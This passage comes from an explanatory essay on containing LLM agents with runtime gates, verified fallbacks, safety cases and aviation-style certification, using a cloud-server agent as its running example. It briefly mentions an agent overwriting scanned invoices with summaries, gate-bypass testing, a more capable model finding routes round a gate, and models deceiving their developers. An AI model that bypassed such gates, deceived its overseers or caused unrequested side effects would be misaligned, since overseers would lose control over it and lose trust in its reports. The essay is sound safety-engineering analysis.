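| Delete an idle internal server | Restore its tested snapshot | Allow, up to ten at a time |
| Change the structure of the live order database | Restoring a snapshot would erase newer orders | Forbid |
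| Delete old snapshots to save storage | None | Forbid |
| Sign a one-year contract for a discount | None | Forbid |
| Warn customers about planned maintenance | None | Forbid |
| Erase a former customer's data on request | A reversal would defeat the purpose | Forbid |

The contract might save more money than all the deletions together. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule in simulated customer service. Its gate blocks a change if it can't find a sufficiently reliable sequence of steps to undo it. In airline tasks, the gate raised the average score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail tasks, it lowered the score of five models, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. The two models that scored highest without the gate scored lower with it in both sets of tasks. These scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the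 gate prevented.

Kang and colleagues' gate looks up the reversing steps in a handwritten list but doesn't run them, and the researchers say that finding the steps doesn't prove recovery will work. The restore test in the cloud example is better evidence, but it shows only that one snapshot worked once. To verify the fallback, engineers would have to prove that the recovery program succeeds from every state in *R*, even if it is interrupted and has to restart. They would also need an accurate model of the provider's interface.

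With such a proof, the Simplex argument would apply, but its conclusion would be weaker than for the car. The braking car never hits the wall, whereas the company may lose a server for up to four hours and is guaranteed only to get it back. That guarantee is enough if the company defines failure as permanent loss or an outage longer than four hours, but not if someone's safety depends on the server during those hours.

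### Which tasks have a fallback?

The Simplex design transfers in full to tasks where every effect stays inside a boundary that a verified program can restore, such as writing code in a sandbox, as long as nothing leaves the sandbox before a separate check. It also transfers in full to machines that already have a verified controller, if the language model only chooses among manoeuvres that this controller can safely abort. SanDRA's fail-safe plan for cars follows this pattern.

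For cloud accounts, refundable payments and plants with human operators, only the structure of the design currently carries over. Each has a monitor and a fallback, but the fallback is one that engineers have tested but not proved, that depends on a person, or that leaves some of the damage in place. Better proofs could move the cloud account into the first group, at least for actions that snapshots can reverse.

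The design doesn't transfer at all to sending messages, publishing, revealing secrets or giving dangerous advice. In these tasks the action itself does the harm, so a fallback would come too late to prevent it. As with the insulin pump, the check has to come before the action. Many jobs contain a few such steps among many harmless ones, and a company can require approval for those few alone. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of runs without an attack, 1,904 of the 8,761 calls needed approval, and the other 78 percent could go ahead without it.

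## What could regulators and developers take from the certification of learned controllers?

A proof about a gate or a recovery program is useful only if people outside the company can judge what it establishes. Aviation authorities have made such judgements about conventional aircraft software for decades and are now deciding what evidence to accept for neural networks.

### What aviation authorities ask for

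Makers of conventional avionics trace each line of code to a written requirement, then show that their tests have exercised all the code. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why neither step works for a neural network. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, and because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, one test can reach 100 percent coverage.

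The amount of evidence required depends on the worst effect a failure could have. Level A is for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones and E for those with no effect on safety.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first rules for AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA still had to respond to them. Meanwhile, applicants work from EASA's concept papers. The March 2024 issue of EASA's guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. In June 2026, EASA released a draft that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026).

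Under this guidance, an applicant has to define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them and test the network on separate data. EASA also requires a numerical bound on how well the results carry over to new inputs, and evidence that converting the network for the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learned from labelled examples before entering service, and none at level A or B.

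The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agrees on the evidence with each applicant. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and leaves the second kind to research. For a fixed network, the FAA wants to know how accurate it is, how confident anyone can be in that figure, how much a small change in the input alters the output, and how the network behaves outside its operating conditions. In the roadmap, the FAA planned an early 2026 position paper on particular uses but gave no date for general guidance.

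A joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, could bring the two agencies closer together, but the draft covers only fixed networks trained on labelled examples, up to level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication date, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The FAA also has a reservation about the draft, because it focuses on how developers build a network and the FAA cares more about evidence from the finished one.

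ASTM F3269, an industry standard from 2017 that was revised in 2021, uses runtime assurance. Engineers have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level the hazard demands. The FAA's roadmap lists runtime assurance as a research topic, so Grosvenor and colleagues overstate the agency's position when they argue that aviation, nuclear and space guidance now converges on an independent runtime check for every consequential action. The roadmap raises three questions about runtime assurance: whether the monitor's model is right, how much confidence the backup deserves, and why the backup isn't in charge all the time if it is safe. The third is easy to answer for a car whose backup is braking, because the car would never arrive if the backup were always in charge, but the first two apply to any agent with a gate.

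The best-documented attempt to get an airborne neural network approved this way involves a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, a level D function. Collins and the FAA agreed on how its evidence could satisfy the rules, but that is not approval of a product. EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected a network that spots other aircraft to be certified by early 2025. But when EASA (2026) summarised its progress for Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026, it listed guidance, research and proposed rules, and no approved product. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such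 systems with confidence. So aviation has no proven method for certifying large networks, though AI regulators and developers can still learn from its caution about levels A and B.

### Practices that need no proof about the network

Several aviation safety practices would work even for a model that nobody can analyse. Frontier AI laws already contain weaker versions of some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 but give developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent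 audits of these developers, starting in 2028. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

| Practice | Aviation | Frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Stated operating conditions | The applicant defines them and supplies evidence across all of them | California: developers publish a model's intended uses and restrictions |
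| Hazard list with failure rates | Each failure has a severity and, for equipment, a maximum rate | Developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, with no required rates |
| Independent safety function | Engineers assure the monitor and backup separately | Developers describe their safeguards, which can depend on the model itself |
| Assessment after changes | Every new version, and any change of onboard computer | California: a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model |
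| Incident reporting | Includes events that could have led to an accident | Mostly severe harm or serious loss of control |

The hazard list is the easiest of these to start. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure must occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and a hazardous one less than about once in ten million. The company with the cloud-server agent could likewise rank its hazards by severity, with losing the only copy of some data above an hour's outage, and an hour's outage above an idle server left running, then set a maximum frequency for each. People could dispute the numbers, which is an advantage over a framework that specifies only "acceptable" risk.

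The largest gap is in incident reporting. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic damage and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, so it would normally exclude an agent destroying a company's database. The EU definition includes serious harm to property, so a large enough loss might count. The FAA roadmap attributes much of aviation's progress to finding and correcting the precursors of accidents. Under today's laws, hardly any such precursors involving the server agent would reach a regulator, including a deletion the gate blocked because the backup was too old, or a backup that failed to restore when nobody needed it.

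The published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start by naming dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and describe the tests and safeguards that apply as a model approaches them. The developers then use tests, monitoring and expert judgement to argue in risk reports that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation certification starts with the consequences of one function failing in one operation. That approach suits an agent with a known set of tools and permissions, though starting from capabilities is a better fit for harms that could occur anywhere.

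Outsiders also need access to the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. In METR's own assessment that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because disclosing it could help other developers move faster. EASA advises authorities to decide early which documents, tests and audit access they need, and what they can review directly. Illinois's auditors will face the same question of access in 2028.

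The EU AI Act contains both approaches. EASA's proposed rules turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models leaves developers to argue that their own agents are safe.

### A specimen claim for the cloud-server agent

Engineers call this a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. One of the many claims in a complete safety case for the cloud-server agent might read as follows (the figures are invented).

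| Part | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Property | The agent deletes a server only if, at that moment, a usable backup under 24 hours old exists and a named employee has approved deleting that server. |
| Assumptions | Every deletion of a server or a backup passes through one gate. The agent can't edit backup or approval records. The cloud provider's interface behaves as modelled. |
| Evidence | A machine-checked proof of the gate's decision code; 200 hours of attempts to bypass the gate, none successful; 3,000 trial restorations of backups, none of which failed. |
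| Residual risk | With 95 percent confidence, at most one backup in 1,000 is unusable. The claim excludes edited or overwritten files and mistaken approvals. |
| Voiding events | A change to the gate, the backup system, the provider's interface, or the agent's tools or permissions; a deletion missing from the gate's records; a backup that fails to restore. |

An auditor can start checking the property without reading any code, by asking employees which events they would call disasters and seeing whether the property forbids each one. The property covers the mislabelled invoice server because it applies to every server, whatever its label. It doesn't cover the agent that replaced scanned invoices with summaries, so the specimen has to list overwritten files as an exclusion.

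The FAA and NASA have explored a useful framework called Overarching Properties, which has three criteria: the stated behaviour is what people need (intent), the system achieves it (correctness), and nothing else the system does is harmful (innocuity). The proof about the gate establishes part of correctness. The invoice summaries fail innocuity, which the FAA roadmap calls the largest challenge for AI.

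To check the assumptions, the auditor should compare the provider's log of deletions with the gate's. If the provider's log shows 212 deletions by the agent's accounts in a year and the gate's log shows 209, three deletions bypassed the gate, and the claim is void no matter how good the proof is. The auditor should also list every account and key that can delete anything, including those the company has forgotten about.

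The auditor can run the proof checker again and confirm that the proof concerns the code now in use. The auditor can also remove the 24-hour check from a copy of the code and see whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the theorem doesn't mean what the company thinks it means. For the trial restorations, the auditor needs to look at which systems were restored. If all 3,000 restorations were of small web servers, they would be little evidence about encrypted databases.

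The residual risk may look small until someone multiplies it. With 200 deletions a year and one unusable backup in 1,000, the chance of at least one deletion without a usable backup is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18 percent.

The company might accept this for temporary servers. Otherwise, the gate can restore each backup on a spare machine before allowing the deletion.

To check the voiding events, the auditor compares the company's change log with the date of the claim. The auditor can also give the agent a new tool in a test account and check that the agent loses its permission to delete servers until someone renews the claim.

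The proof about the gate still holds when the model changes, but the attempts to bypass the gate used the old model, and a more capable one might find a route that the old one missed. The company should therefore repeat those attempts for each new model. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend treating the contracts between components as versioned documents that change with the model, its data and its operating conditions.

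The model's developer could not make this claim for the company, because it does not control the gate or the backups. It could make such claims about agents that it both develops and operates on its own servers. California's law already requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so these agents would be a natural place to start.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

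Could the company skip the proof and simply test the agent for longer? If each task fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95 percent confidence, the company needs

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free tests at 10,000 a day |
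|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 10 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 820 years |

A clean record is also weaker evidence of future performance than people tend to expect. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before testing, then after *n* clean tasks the chance that the next *m* are all clean is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 3,000 clean tasks, the chance of another 3,000 is about 50 percent, and the chance of another 100,000 is about 3 percent. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could be more optimistic, but that optimism would rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the test record.

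Aviation engineers show that a dangerous outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance by calculating it from the failure rates of separate parts, not by testing whole aircraft. They also design the aircraft so that such an outcome requires several failures at once. Software has no failure rate in this calculation. Instead, it has an assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it.

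The same approach can work for an agent with a gate. Suppose tests show that the agent attempts a forbidden deletion in at most one task in 1,000, and that the gate wrongly allows at most one such attempt in 10,000. If the two failures are independent and the agent makes one attempt per task, a forbidden deletion happens in at most one task in ten million. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 trials without a failure for the agent and 30,000 for the gate, while testing the combination directly would take 30 million.

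The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the agent and the gate fail independently. If one task in 100,000 involves a false backup record that misleads both, forbidden deletions are at least 100 times as frequent as calculated. Such records are so rare that separate tests of the agent and the gate would probably miss them. An auditor therefore has to look for whatever the two share, such as records, software or a model. Where no separate check exists, as with dangerous advice in open conversation, the developer should claim only the failure rate that its tests support.

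### Slow rules and misplaced confidence

Developers can object that models change faster than anyone can certify them, and aviation's experience supports this. The committee behind the joint standard began work in 2019 and received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot. Its analysis of reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language-model agents, is due in mid-2027. The FAA also accepts in its roadmap that having to assure each version limits how often a maker can update a network.

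Copying the whole certification process would therefore be a mistake. The specimen claim avoids most of the delay because its proof concerns a small program that seldom changes, and a new model requires repeating only the tests that depend on it. Similarly, when onboard hardware changes, EASA has the applicant analyse which objectives the change affects and reassess those. This approach doesn't help with claims about the model's judgement or honesty, because the developer would have to establish them again for every release.

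Formal claims can also create false confidence. A manager who hears that the server agent is "formally verified" may give it access to the customer database, which the proof did not cover. Aviation's vocabulary could make this worse because SAE International and EUROCAE describe a deployed network as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which leaves no term for an agent whose formal claim covers deletions but not edits.

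Printing the exclusions next to the claim helps only if people read them, so tying the claim to permissions is more dependable. The claim about deletions would permit use of the deletion tool and nothing else. Access to the customer database would need its own claim, and any event that voided a claim would automatically withdraw the permission based on it.
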